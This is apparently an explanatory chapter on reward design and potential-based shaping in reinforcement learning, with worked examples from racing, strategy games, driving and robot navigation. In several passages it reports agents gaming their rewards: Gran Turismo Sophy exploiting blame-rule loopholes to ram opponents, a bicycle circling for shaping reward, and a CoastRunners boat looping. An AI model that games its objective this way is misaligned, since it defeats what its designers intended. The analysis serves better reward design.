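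They also tested whether the list was necessary. In a small experiment, they rewarded an agent only for winning or losing and lengthened its time horizon from 180 seconds to an hour, which required a γ of 0.99996. By the usual definition of a horizon, a reward one horizon away keeps about 37% of its value. At the start of a 45-minute game, a win at the end keeps about 47% of its value with the longer horizon, but less than a millionth with the 180-second horizon.

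Researchers were surprised that the agent rewarded only for winning learned to beat a hand-written opponent consistently. It reached 155 on TrueSkill, a rating based on match results, compared with 100 for that opponent. It needed far more practice than the agent with the full list of rewards, and seemed weaker at the start of games but able to coordinate fights near the end. The full list evidently made learning faster, but wasn't necessary for learning to play reasonably well. The experiment can't show whether a win-only agent would have reached the full system's strength.

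Smaller projects use similar lists of rewards, with less tuning. In *Gym-μRTS* (2021), which covers a simple strategy game, a win earns 10, each new combat unit earns 4 and each valid attack earns 1. An agent that builds three combat units earns 12, more than it would for winning. The researchers picked the weights by hand with very little tuning and acknowledged that other good behaviour could earn more than a win. They avoided a much larger reward for winning because, in their experience, large rewards could make the learning algorithm perform worse. They recorded wins and losses separately from the reward to check what the agent had achieved.

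### Teaching a racing car manners

A racing driver can finish first by ramming the other cars, so a reward for winning is not enough. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, describe Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that Sony AI trained for a PlayStation racing game. Its reward was a weighted sum of these terms, with weights that the team tuned by hand for each track:

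| Term | Amount before weighting |
|---|---|
| Progress | metres gained along the centre line, or 0 while off the course |
| Passing | metres gained on nearby opponents, minus metres lost |
| Leaving the course | minus time off course × speed² |
| Touching a wall | minus contact time × speed² |
| Tyre slip | a penalty that grows as the tyres slip sideways |
| Any collision | −1, whoever caused it |
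| Hitting a car from behind | minus the square of the difference in velocity |
| Unsporting collision | −1, on the Sarthe track only |

The course penalty penalizes drivers for cutting corners. It rises with the square of speed, so a tenth of a second off the course adds 1,000 units at 100 km/h and 4,000 at 200 km/h, before weighting. On Sarthe, where cars go much faster, squaring the speed would have produced extreme values, so the team used unsquared speed. They also left out the tyre-slip term on that track.

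When the agent was rewarded only for progress, it learned to follow a fast opponent and earn reward for the distance covered without risking a crash. The passing term fixed this by rewarding it for gaining ground on any car up to 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind. Moving from 40 metres behind a car to 20 metres in front earns 60 in total, and dropping back the same distance loses 60. The designers made the gain and loss equal to keep the agent from earning points by passing the same car repeatedly.

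None of these terms rewards finishing first, and a finishing bonus would have had little effect until the last few seconds. Sophy made ten decisions a second with γ = 0.9896, so a reward 30 seconds away counted for about 4% of its value. Discounting also makes the passing term less symmetric. If an opponent retakes the place ten seconds later, the loss has only 35% of the gain's weight in the agent's decision to pass. This may be one reason why, as Wurman and colleagues report, Sophy passed at the first opportunity on a straight, sometimes leaving the opponent enough room to pass it again.

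Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes several attempts to set the reward terms for collisions. Racing stewards, who penalise drivers, consider who caused a collision and what happened afterwards, but the agent received only a signal from the game that two cars had touched. The team first penalised every collision, and the agent sometimes braked or gave way when another car came near. When the team made the penalty very large to demonstrate the effect, the agent pulled off the road, waited for everyone to pass and then drove alone.

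The designers next tried to penalise only collisions that the agent caused. They had too few labelled examples to train a program to assign blame, so they wrote rules based on conversations with stewards. Every version had loopholes that let the agent hit opponents without a penalty. Just over a week before its first public race, in July 2021, the agent was pushing cars out of the way and blocking aggressively. The test drivers said stewards would disqualify it from the event.

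The final version combined a small penalty for any contact, which closed the loopholes, with larger ones for clear misconduct, which punished the worst collisions without making the agent too cautious around other cars. In July, the four Sophy cars lost 86–70 to the human team and received two collision penalties and a warning, compared with one penalty for the humans. After further changes to the training, the network and the rewards, they won the October rematch 104–52.

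At first, a penalty for any collision made the agent timid, but later the same kind of penalty did not. Sony AI attributes the change to the agent's better driving skill and better practice opponents. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions. Those that trained against aggressive opponents learned that being near another car usually led to a crash, so they kept away. The agents' behaviour therefore depended on their opponents as well as the reward.

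Wurman and colleagues chose their best driving policy through tests and human judgment rather than by its reward. They saved thousands of policies during training, tested them for speed and collisions, and had a committee of people review the best. Test drivers at the game's developer then raced against the final candidates, and their opinions counted towards the choice.

### Letting designers choose a style

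A designer who wants a character to look stealthy or reckless may have no rule to start from, whereas Sophy's team could consult stewards about what counted as bad driving. Aytemiz, Jacob and Devlin (2021) argue in *Acting with Style* that this is one reason game companies made little use of reinforcement learning. Designers need to specify how an agent succeeds as well as what it achieves, and they often can't edit the reward code themselves.

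Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* describes an experiment in which an agent had to go round two walls to reach a goal. When rewarded for speed, the agent dragged itself along the walls, which was quick but looked unnatural. The researchers, acting as designers, wanted a more central path, but a penalty for being near the walls could push the agent too far from them.

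They started with an agent that could already reach the goal and compared pairs of short clips of its movements, choosing the one closer to the style they wanted. A second network learned a style reward from these choices, and training continued on

total reward = A × style reward + B × task reward

Fifty comparisons were enough to produce the desired path. But when the style reward was weighted too heavily, the agent ignored the goal and went to the point farthest from the walls. Potential-based shaping, which adds rewards without changing the best policy for the original task, reduced this problem.

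The weights A and B still mean little to a designer, so Aytemiz and colleagues let the designer set a minimum task performance instead. A program then adjusts the weight on style during training. Their example is a car that must finish a level in 30 seconds while driving as recklessly as possible. To see how the weight changes, suppose an agent loses one point a second and initially takes 10 seconds, and the designer allows 15. With a maximum style weight of 4, the program uses 4 when the agent takes 10 seconds, 2.4 at 12 seconds and 0 at 15.

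In the wall experiment, looser limits on task performance let the agent stay farther from the walls. When the limit equalled its starting performance, it had no time to spare and hardly changed its path. The researchers had not yet tested the method with working designers, and they expected more complex games and styles to need more than 50 comparisons.

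## When intermediate rewards change the best behaviour

Reward shaping can speed up learning, but it can also make some other behaviour earn more reward than completing the task. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) encountered this problem with a simulated bicycle in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their agent had to learn to balance and to ride to a particular place at the same time, so they used shaping, an idea from behavioural psychology in which a trainer rewards an animal for small steps towards the desired behaviour.

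In one team's first experiments, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes the team's explanation that the reward function favoured this behaviour.

Circling earned reward for the same reason as shuttling on the puddle floor. On each lap of a circle with a radius of 30 metres, for example, the bicycle is rewarded for moving 60 metres closer to the goal and receives no penalty for moving 60 metres back.

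### A loop worth more than the goal

Discounting doesn't always make such loops unprofitable. Suppose an agent in a short corridor starts three steps from a goal worth 10. The designer adds 1 for every step closer and charges nothing for a step back. With γ = 0.99, going straight to the goal returns

1 + 0.99 × 1 + 0.99² × (1 + 10) ≈ 12.8

An agent that steps forward and back for ever earns 1 on every other step, which returns

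1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3

Without the bonus, the direct route returns 9.8 and shuttling returns nothing. To keep the bonus and still make the direct route the best policy, the designer would have to raise the value of the goal from 10 to about 49.

Lowering γ to 0.9 would also work, because the direct route then returns 10.8 and shuttling only 5.3. But a designer who tested the rewards at 0.9 and later raised γ to 0.99 would create the loop without changing any rewards.

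Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tried a bonus of this kind on small grid maps. They calculated that moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells would return about 2.0, on the same order as the return for reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents they trained with the bonus learned the task. In driving, shaping can leave a car following slower traffic indefinitely, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025).

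One way to stop the loop is to give each bonus only once. The street-navigation agent in *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) earned early rewards within 200 metres of its goal, and they grew as it approached. Each panorama gave a reward at most once, and only if the agent was getting closer. Suppose a route passes panoramas at 180, 160, 140 and 120 metres. Under the designers' formula, the agent earns 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 of the goal's reward, or twice the goal's reward in total. A winding route past more panoramas can therefore earn more than a direct one. The designers acknowledged that longer paths could earn slightly more, and left the early rewards out of their reported results.

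Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* environments penalize retreating instead. The reward for each step is proportional to the old distance to the goal minus the new one, so a step back loses as much reward as a step forward gains. In the corridor, shuttling would then earn a total of only about 0.5. The total is still positive because discounting makes each loss slightly smaller than the gain before it, as it did in Gran Turismo Sophy's reward for passing other cars.

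### Bonuses that cancel exactly

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that removes this imbalance. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds the following reward to each move from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem is that adding F leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses.

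To prove it, add up the discounted bonuses over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁), and the next one takes it away. The same happens to every later potential except the last, so after T steps the sum is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the run ends in a state with a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. If the run continues forever and the potentials stay within fixed limits, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks towards 0, which again leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent can't choose its starting state, so every policy's total reward changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

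In the corridor, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal. The starting potential is −3, so every policy should gain exactly 3. The step from distance 3 to distance 2 earns 0.99 × (−2) + 3 = 1.02, and the next two steps earn 1.01 and 1.00. After discounting, the three rewards add up to 3. A step back from distance 2 to distance 3 earns −0.97, so stepping forward and back is worth 1.02 − 0.99 × 0.97 ≈ 0.06. Repeating this forever also adds up to 3 after discounting.

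| Rewards | Straight to the goal | Shuttling for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 9.8 | 0 |
| Goal, plus 1 for each step closer | 12.8 | 50.3 |
| Goal, plus 1 for each step closer and −1 for each step back | 12.8 | 0.5 |
| Goal, plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | 12.8 | 3.0 |

Of the three bonuses, only the potential-based one keeps the difference between the two policies at 9.8.

Klassen's proof works one state at a time. Let Q(s, a) be the best return available after taking action a in state s. Adding F changes Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in that state, the best action stays the best. The returns of other policies shift by the same amount, so a policy that is nearly optimal with the bonuses is also nearly optimal without them.

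### When other bonuses are safe

Ng and colleagues also showed that for any bonus that isn't potential-based, there is some task in which it makes a worse policy optimal. A designer who knows nothing about how the environment works therefore can't rely on any other form. In a particular task, though, another bonus may do no harm. For example, adding 1 for each step closer doesn't change the best policy in the corridor when γ is 0.9.

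Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, prove that harmless bonuses of other kinds exist in any non-trivial environment. A simple example is a penalty of 1 for every step back in the corridor. It lowers the return from shuttling but not from the direct route, so it changes the returns of different policies by different amounts without changing which policy is best.

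That penalty is safe because the designer already knows that stepping back is a mistake. Forbes and colleagues' method, ADOPS, relies instead on the learner's separate estimates of the task reward and the bonuses that each choice will lead to. It adjusts a bonus only when the bonus would make the agent prefer an action that the task reward alone doesn't favour, or reject one that it does. The ideal version uses the true values, so in practice the protection depends on how accurate the estimates are.

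Forbes and colleagues tested ADOPS on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which agents rarely find a reward by chance. Researchers often add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states in such games, but the agent may then pursue novelty at the expense of the score. In Montezuma's Revenge, it tends to seek out risky situations, a habit researchers call "dancing with skulls". ADOPS outperformed the ordinary novelty bonus, which none of the earlier methods for making such bonuses safe did.

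One of those earlier methods takes back all the bonuses at the last step of an episode. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 received 1,000 steps earlier requires a penalty of about 23,000. Penalties this large may be one reason the method does badly in long episodes.

### Shaping as a first guess

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a designer can also give the learner the information in a potential without adding any bonus. The result applies to algorithms that store a Q-value, an estimate of Q(s, a), for each action in each state. A learner whose Q-values start at Φ(s) makes the same updates as one that starts them at 0 and receives the shaping rewards.

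Suppose two such learners step from distance 3 to distance 2 in the corridor, and each moves its estimate halfway towards the new evidence. The shaped learner starts at 0 and receives a reward of 1.02, so its estimate rises by 0.51. The other learner starts at −3, and the discounted value of its next state is 0.99 × (−2) = −1.98. This is 1.02 higher, so its estimate also rises by 0.51. The learners' estimates still differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so the learners behave identically if they choose actions by comparing those estimates.

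Sutton and Barto recommended putting a designer's knowledge into the learner's initial estimates rather than into the objective. Wiewiora's result means that potential-based shaping does this, even though it looks like a change to the reward.

The ideal first guess would be the highest return available from each state, though a designer who knew these returns would already have solved the task. In the corridor, they are 9.801, 9.9 and 10 at 3, 2 and 1 steps from the goal. If the designer uses them as potentials, the step from 3 to 2 earns 0.99 × 9.9 − 9.801 = 0, and the step back earns about −0.2. Every correct step earns 0 in total and every mistake earns less than 0, so the agent can judge a move immediately.

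Klassen describes the rougher estimates that Ng and colleagues used in a grid world. Each step gave a reward of −1, and a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The agent could expect to get about 0.8 cells closer to the goal per step, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. The potential ten cells from the goal was therefore −12.5.

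In another version, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. Each flag raised the potential by a fifth of the estimated trip length. For a trip of 40 steps, the potential went from −36 with no flags to −4 with all four. The state had to include the flags collected so far, since the same cell now had several potentials.

### Final states

If a run ends, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on the final state, which the agent can influence. The designer therefore has to set the potential Φ to 0 in every final state, including those in which the agent has failed.

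Suppose the corridor also has a side exit worth 12, one step from the start and four steps from the goal. Without the bonus, the side exit returns 12 and the goal returns 9.8, so the agent should take the side exit. If the designer sets the potential to minus the distance to the goal everywhere, the side exit has a potential of −4. The bonus for entering it is then 0.99 × (−4) + 3 = −0.96, so the side exit returns 11.0 and the goal returns 12.8, which gives the agent a reason to choose the goal even though it is the worse exit. If the side exit has a potential of 0 instead, it returns 15 and remains the better choice.

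Setting these potentials to 0 can cause trouble during learning. In one of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's tasks, stepping into lava ends the run. Their potentials were negative everywhere else, so stepping into lava raised the potential to 0 and earned a bonus. With a potential based on straight-line distance, this bonus was about 0.5 halfway to the goal, compared with about 0.12 for the best ordinary step. Dying was never the best policy, because the bonuses over the whole run had the same total whether the agent died or reached the goal. Even so, this potential caused more than twice as many deaths in lava early in training.

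### Learning can still go wrong

The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but not that a learner will find it sooner. If a designer reversed the sign in the corridor and used plus the distance as the potential, the direct route would return 6.8 and shuttling −3, so going to the goal would still be best. But the first step towards the goal would earn −1.02, and a step back from distance 2 would earn 0.97. An agent that had never reached the goal would learn to stay away from it, and might take a very long time to discover the reward of 10.

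Subtler errors in a potential also matter. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two potentials, straight-line distance and the length of the shortest open route, on maps where a line of lava with a single gap crossed the agent's way. A straight line to the goal can lead into the lava instead of through the gap. Agents with the shortest-route potential learned faster than agents without shaping, whether they could see seven-by-seven or five-by-five cells around them, while straight-line distance gave no clear benefit. Each condition had only ten runs, and the weakest of the statistical comparisons barely passed the usual threshold (p = 0.0499).

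Even with the shortest-route potential, some agents with the smaller view got stuck in loops and never learned on maps with a wall instead of lava. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that a small reward for standing still might be the cause. In the corridor, an agent that waits at distance 3 earns 0.99 × (−3) + 3 = 0.03 per step. This follows from the theorem, since waiting for ever must also gain exactly 3. However, a learning algorithm that responds to short stretches of reward may favour waiting.

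A designer can remove this reward for waiting by adding a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones. If the constant is 3 in the corridor, waiting earns nothing at distance 3 and loses 0.01 per step at distance 2. However, the step into the goal now earns an intermediate reward of −2, so arriving earns 8 instead of 10. Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted their potential this way and the loops remained, so the reward for waiting can't be the whole explanation.

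### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee still holds if each bonus uses the potential each state had when the agent was in it. The sum of the bonuses still telescopes, leaving only the potential the starting state had when the agent started there.

In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed learning the potential from an expert's advice. The expert rewards recommended actions, and the algorithm gradually turns those rewards into a potential for each action in each state. They claimed that the best policy would not change if all the potentials started at 0. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identified an error in the proof. The bonuses shift an action's estimated return by its current potential, which is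 no longer 0 once learning begins. Two actions in the same state can have different potentials, so the shift can change which action looks best.

Behboudian and colleagues showed the problem on a two-by-two grid with an expert who rewarded moves away from the goal. Agents using the 2015 method didn't settle on the best route, even with more exploration. When the experimenters added the current potential back before the agent compared actions, the agent found the best route despite the bad advice.

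When the advice was good, their correction made the agent learn more slowly than it did with no advice. The potentials became more negative as the expert rewarded the right moves, so adding back the latest value took away more than the earlier bonuses had given and discouraged those moves.

Behboudian and colleagues then left the reward unchanged and let the advice influence only the agent's choice of actions, with a weight that fell to 0 during training. The agent learned faster with good advice and eventually recovered from bad advice. But they tuned how quickly the weight fell to suit the quality of the advice, which a designer may not know in advance.

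Designers can fade out a shaping reward in a similar way. *Emergence of a Flow-Assisted Casting Strategy for Olfactory Navigation* (2026) describes an agent that tracks a smell to its source. The potential used for the shaping reward is minus the distance to the source divided by the agent's speed, or roughly minus the remaining travel time. The designers multiplied the shaping reward by a weight that shrank exponentially over training.

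Many current learning algorithms store and reuse past experience, so bonuses calculated from an old potential can be mixed with newer ones. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods whose rewards adapt during training. Researchers do not yet know how fast a reward can change before it makes learning unstable.

### A wrong task reward stays wrong

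Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the task reward even when that policy isn't what the designer wants. The smell-tracking agent, for example, also earned a bonus for moving towards a stronger smell, which the designers counted as part of the original reward. If that bonus favoured a poor route, the potential-based term would not correct the preference.

The same applies to the boat in CoastRunners. Suppose OpenAI had kept the game's score as the task reward and added a potential-based bonus for progress around the course. If circling in the lagoon had the highest return without the bonus, it would still have the highest return with it. Early in training, the bonus might have led the agent to finish races, perhaps for so long that it never found the lagoon. With more exploration, though, it would be more likely to find the lagoon and start circling.

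## Weighing collisions, delay and comfort in driving and robot navigation

Even with potential-based shaping, the designer still has to get the task reward right. For cars and mobile robots, that reward usually covers several kinds of harm. A delivery robot can arrive late, bump into someone or crowd people who are standing in its way. Most designers combine such harms in a weighted sum, which for one trip might be

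G = −1 × (seconds taken) − 60 × (bumps) − 5 × (people crowded)

These weights are invented, but any weights determine how much of one harm is equivalent to another. Here a bump carries the same penalty as a minute's delay or crowding 12 people. Suppose a shortcut saves 30 seconds but has a 40% chance of a bump. The expected penalty for the bump is 24, less than the 30 for the delay, so the robot takes the shortcut. It would go the long way only if the chance of a bump rose above 50%.

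Few people could say how many seconds of delay are as bad as a bump. Knox and colleagues use a test whose result is easier to judge. They find how likely success must be before an objective favours attempting a trip over staying put.

### How much risk an objective accepts

Take three outcomes of a drive, from worst to best. In A the car crashes, in B it stays parked, and in C it arrives safely. Staying parked is certain to produce B, while setting off produces C with probability p and A otherwise. The *indifference point* is the value of p at which the objective rates the two choices equally:

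G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A)

The right-hand side equals G(A) + p[G(C) − G(A)]. Subtracting G(A) from both sides and dividing gives

p = [G(B) − G(A)] / [G(C) − G(A)]

If the car's real chance of success is higher than this, the objective favours driving. The same result can be written as odds:

p/(1 − p) = [G(B) − G(A)] / [G(C) − G(B)]

The number of safe trips that make up for one crash is the loss from a crash, compared with staying parked, divided by the gain from a safe arrival.

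Knox and colleagues apply the test to a reward that Isele and colleagues published in 2018 for a car turning at an intersection. The car loses 0.01 every 0.2 seconds, gains 1 for getting across and loses 10 for a collision. A successful turn takes about four seconds, or 20 steps, so it returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway returns −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. Waiting until the 20-second limit returns −1. The indifference point is therefore

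p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 9.1/10.9 ≈ 0.835

The objective favours attempting the turn as long as the car crashes in fewer than about one attempt in six, even though the penalty for a crash is ten times as large as the reward for success. At the indifference point, where five successful turns make up for one crash, the car has a collision every 0.11 km because each turn is only about 20 metres long.

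### Driving rewards that rank a crash above staying parked

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they had found at a leading robotics or machine-learning venue. They studied ten in detail, usually with help from the researchers who wrote them, and could estimate the three returns for nine. In the tenth, a collision seemed impossible.

Seven of the nine rewards gave a higher return to a car that drove well until it crashed halfway than to one that stayed parked. Six of those seven were meant for driving, and the other came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

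The reward function published with CARLA, an open driving simulator, gives 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. As Knox and colleagues describe it, damage runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of −0.00002, so wrecking the car subtracts as much as losing 0.02 mm of progress. Being entirely in the wrong lane subtracts 2 points. If the car reaches 60 km/h, then moves entirely into the wrong lane and crashes halfway along a 1 km route, it gets 500 + 3 − 2, or about 501 points. A parked car gets 0. A car that completes the route gets 1,003, and most of the difference between that and the crashed car's total is the reward for the 500 metres the crashed car didn't drive.

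In another system, CIRL, the car receives a reward equal to its speed in km/h every tenth of a second and a penalty of 100 for hitting a vehicle. At 60 km/h, the reward adds up to 600 a second, so a collision cancels a sixth of a second of driving. This balance depends on the length of the time step. If an engineer shortened the step to a twentieth of a second without changing the penalty or the reward per step, a collision would cancel only a twelfth of a second of driving.

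In all seven cases, arriving safely returned about two to three times as much as crashing halfway, so these rankings don't mean that a trained car would crash on purpose. They matter when the car can't drive safely, perhaps because of heavy snow, and ought to stay where it is.

The two remaining rewards put staying parked above crashing, but they still accepted a great deal of risk. One was the intersection reward. The other came from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, whose collision penalty rises with the square of the car's speed. Its indifference point was 0.96, or one collision every 1.02 km. (Knox and colleagues print a return of −515.71 for the crash, but their formula gives about −2,342, which is the figure that leads to 0.96.)

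For comparison, they estimated how far American drivers travel per police-reported collision. To represent a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, they multiplied the crash risk for that age group by 37. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than a drunk teenager's. Even under the LeTS-Drive reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often would be acceptable.

The comparison is rough, since the police never hear about many minor bumps and Knox and colleagues had to assume some route lengths and speeds, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for such errors. That factor implies about 2,000 km per collision for the drunk teenager. To hold the car at the intersection to the same standard, Isele and colleagues would have had to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 180,000.

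The indifference point is one of eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose. Failing any of the first four reveals a flaw in the reward, while failing one of the others is a warning.

| Problem to look for | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|
| Rewards for a method instead of an outcome | 13 of 19, and arguably 2 more |
| A ranking of trips that people would reject | 7 of 9 |
| Too much tolerance of risk | 9 of 9, including the racing game |
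| Loopholes that a learner can find | no disastrous ones, but a racing agent kept to the middle of the track |
| Missing outcomes, such as passenger comfort | no count |
| The same outcome counted twice, such as repair costs and collision damage | no count |
| Tuning by trial and error | all 8 whose authors described their process |
| An incomplete description of the problem | 9 of 10 |

Designers rewarded methods such as staying in the centre of the lane, overtaking, steering straight and not changing lanes. These are reasonable habits, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from someone behaving unpredictably. Eight of the ten papers studied in detail contained shaping of this kind. None stated which part of the reward defined the task and which was a hint.

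### When a severe penalty teaches a car not to move

Designers have a reason to keep collision penalties low. An agent early in training crashes often, so under a severe penalty the learning algorithm may correctly find that standing still scores better than driving badly. The car then stops getting the practice it needs. When designers made the collision penalty very large for Gran Turismo Sophy, the agent pulled off the road.

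The intersection reward shows how the right penalty for learning depends on skill. A successful turn gains 1.8 compared with waiting. If the car crashes in a fraction q of its attempts and each crash loses L compared with waiting, attempting the turn is better when

(1 − q) × 1.8 > q × L

A car that crashes half the time should attempt the turn only if the crash penalty L is below 1.8. If it crashes once in ten attempts, the limit is about 16, and if it crashes once in a thousand, about 1,800. A penalty low enough to keep an unskilled car moving is therefore far too small for a skilled one.

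Knox and colleagues reply that the true reward is part of the task, so it shouldn't change with how well the car drives. They suggest giving the learner a good starting policy or using explicit shaping. The designer would set the final collision penalty according to the risk people accept, start training with a smaller penalty, and raise it as the car improves. Once the penalty reached its final value, the best policy under it would also be the best under the true reward.

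They didn't test this schedule. A learner might also carry habits from the lenient stage into the strict one, or stop moving if the penalty rose faster than its skill. But the reply does answer the claim that a car can't learn unless its reward tolerates frequent crashes.

### What robots among pedestrians are rewarded for

Three systems published in 2026 give some idea of what has changed since the driving review, though they are too few to represent the whole field. They control small robots that move among pedestrians, so a collision is usually less serious than one with a car.

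Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, describe JESSI, which steers a robot using laser measurements of its surroundings. Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, describe CALF, which does the same with a laser mounted at ankle height. OpenSocInt, from Sanchez, Reinke and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocInt*, is a simulator for training such robots. These are their main rewards for events:

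| Event | JESSI | CALF | OpenSocInt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 1 | largest reward | 500 |
| Hitting a person | −0.5 | −50 (active) or −3.5 (passive) | −500 |
| Hitting an obstacle | −0.05 | −30 | −500 |
| Running out of time | 0 | −9 | no separate charge |

The values can be compared only within a column. JESSI's reward penalizes hitting a person ten times as much as hitting an obstacle, while OpenSocInt's penalizes both equally. All three rewards penalize hitting a person, and JESSI's base reward gives 0 for standing still away from people, so it passes the ranking test that seven of the driving rewards failed.

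It accepts a lot of risk, however. Ignoring discounting and the smaller terms, the indifference point between reaching the goal and hitting a person is

p = (0 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) = 1/3

The base reward therefore favours moving over standing still whenever the chance of success is above one third, even if every failed attempt hits a person. If failed attempts hit obstacles instead, the threshold is 0.05/1.05, or about 5%. JESSI's full reward also adds a small reward for progress towards the goal. If progress is measured in metres, a 10-metre trip earns another 0.3, and the threshold when failed attempts hit a person halfway falls to about 21%.

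The trained robots were much safer than this. In Van Der Meer and colleagues' simulated tests, the three versions of JESSI hit people in at most 0.3% of runs. They could usually reach the goal without touching anyone, which scores higher than risking a collision. A low collision penalty is more dangerous when the robot can only wait or push through.

JESSI's reward also puts a price on discomfort. When the gap d between the robot and the nearest person is less than 0.2 metres, each quarter-second step costs

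(0.2 − d) × 0.25 / 2

At a gap of 10 cm the penalty is 0.05 a second, so spending ten seconds that close to someone carries the same penalty as hitting them. A robot that passes people at 30 cm gets no penalty in training, but it does badly on one of the test measures, the share of the route on which it stays more than 50 cm from everyone.

### Who caused the collision

CALF's reward distinguishes collisions that the robot could have prevented from those it probably couldn't. Vaglio and colleagues define an *active* collision as one in which the robot is moving faster than 0.1 m/s and the person is within 1.5 metres and no more than 45 degrees from straight ahead. Every other contact with a person is *passive*. The penalty is 50 for an active collision and 3.5 for a passive one, such as when someone walks into the robot while it waits.

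This avoids punishing a robot for standing still in a crowd, but the boundary has odd effects. If a moving robot clips someone 50 degrees to its side, the contact counts as passive and draws a fourteenth of the penalty for active contact. The blame rules that Sophy's designers wrote had similar loopholes.

A passive collision also carries a smaller penalty than running out of time, and either event ends the episode. A robot about to run out of time would therefore lose 5.5 less if it stopped in someone's path and let them walk into it. This could easily happen in training, because the simulated pedestrians don't react to the robot. This is a weakness in the penalties, but Vaglio and colleagues don't describe the robot behaving this way.

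The reward for giving way could also keep a robot waiting behind a person who never moves, because the designers have rewarded stopping itself. When somebody is in the zone ahead, a stopped robot earns up to 0.1 per step, depending on how close they are. With a person standing 0.75 metres away, it earns 0.05 and loses the usual 0.02 for the step, a net gain of 0.03. Over a full episode of 500 steps, that adds up to 15, more than the 9 it loses for running out of time. Going round the person and collecting the goal reward should normally be worth more than waiting.

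In OpenSocInt, Sanchez and colleagues describe a penalty for every step, but their formula puts a minus sign in front of a weight that they give as −5. Taken literally, the formula adds 5 to the reward at each step. This may be a misprint, so anyone reusing the reward should check the released code first.

Suppose a robot reaches the goal in 40 steps, crashes after 20, or stands still for 100. These lengths are invented, and the example counts only a reward of 500 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 500 for crashing, and a reward or penalty for each step. With a penalty of 5 per step, the returns are 300, −600 and −500. The indifference point, the chance of success at which trying for the goal and standing still have equal expected returns, is then 11%, which favours reckless attempts. With a reward of 5 per step, the returns are 700, −400 and 500, and the indifference point rises to 82%,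 which favours waiting.

The simulated people caused a different problem because they moved away from anything that came close. In early experiments, the robot learned to push them aside and drive straight to its goal. Sanchez and colleagues solved this by making the people ignore the robot. JESSI and CALF also train with people who don't react, so the robot has to avoid them itself. In all three systems, both the weights and the behaviour of the simulated people affect how courteous the robot learns to be.

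### Tuning rewards by trial and error

Vaglio and colleagues chose CALF's weights through preliminary training runs, which is still the usual approach. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experienced practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. A designer trains an agent, watches what it does, changes the reward and tries again.

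To study the consequences, Booth and colleagues gave a small task called Hungry Thirsty to 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students. An agent lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and each episode lasts 200 steps. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

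Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They could have specified the correct objective by giving 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. The algorithms could learn from that reward, but 97% of participants added hints.

In this very small task, 83% of the participants' final rewards led to the correct optimal policy when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% did when the two were in opposite corners.

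One participant's choices show how this happened:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Not hungry, but thirsty | −0.35 |
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 1 |

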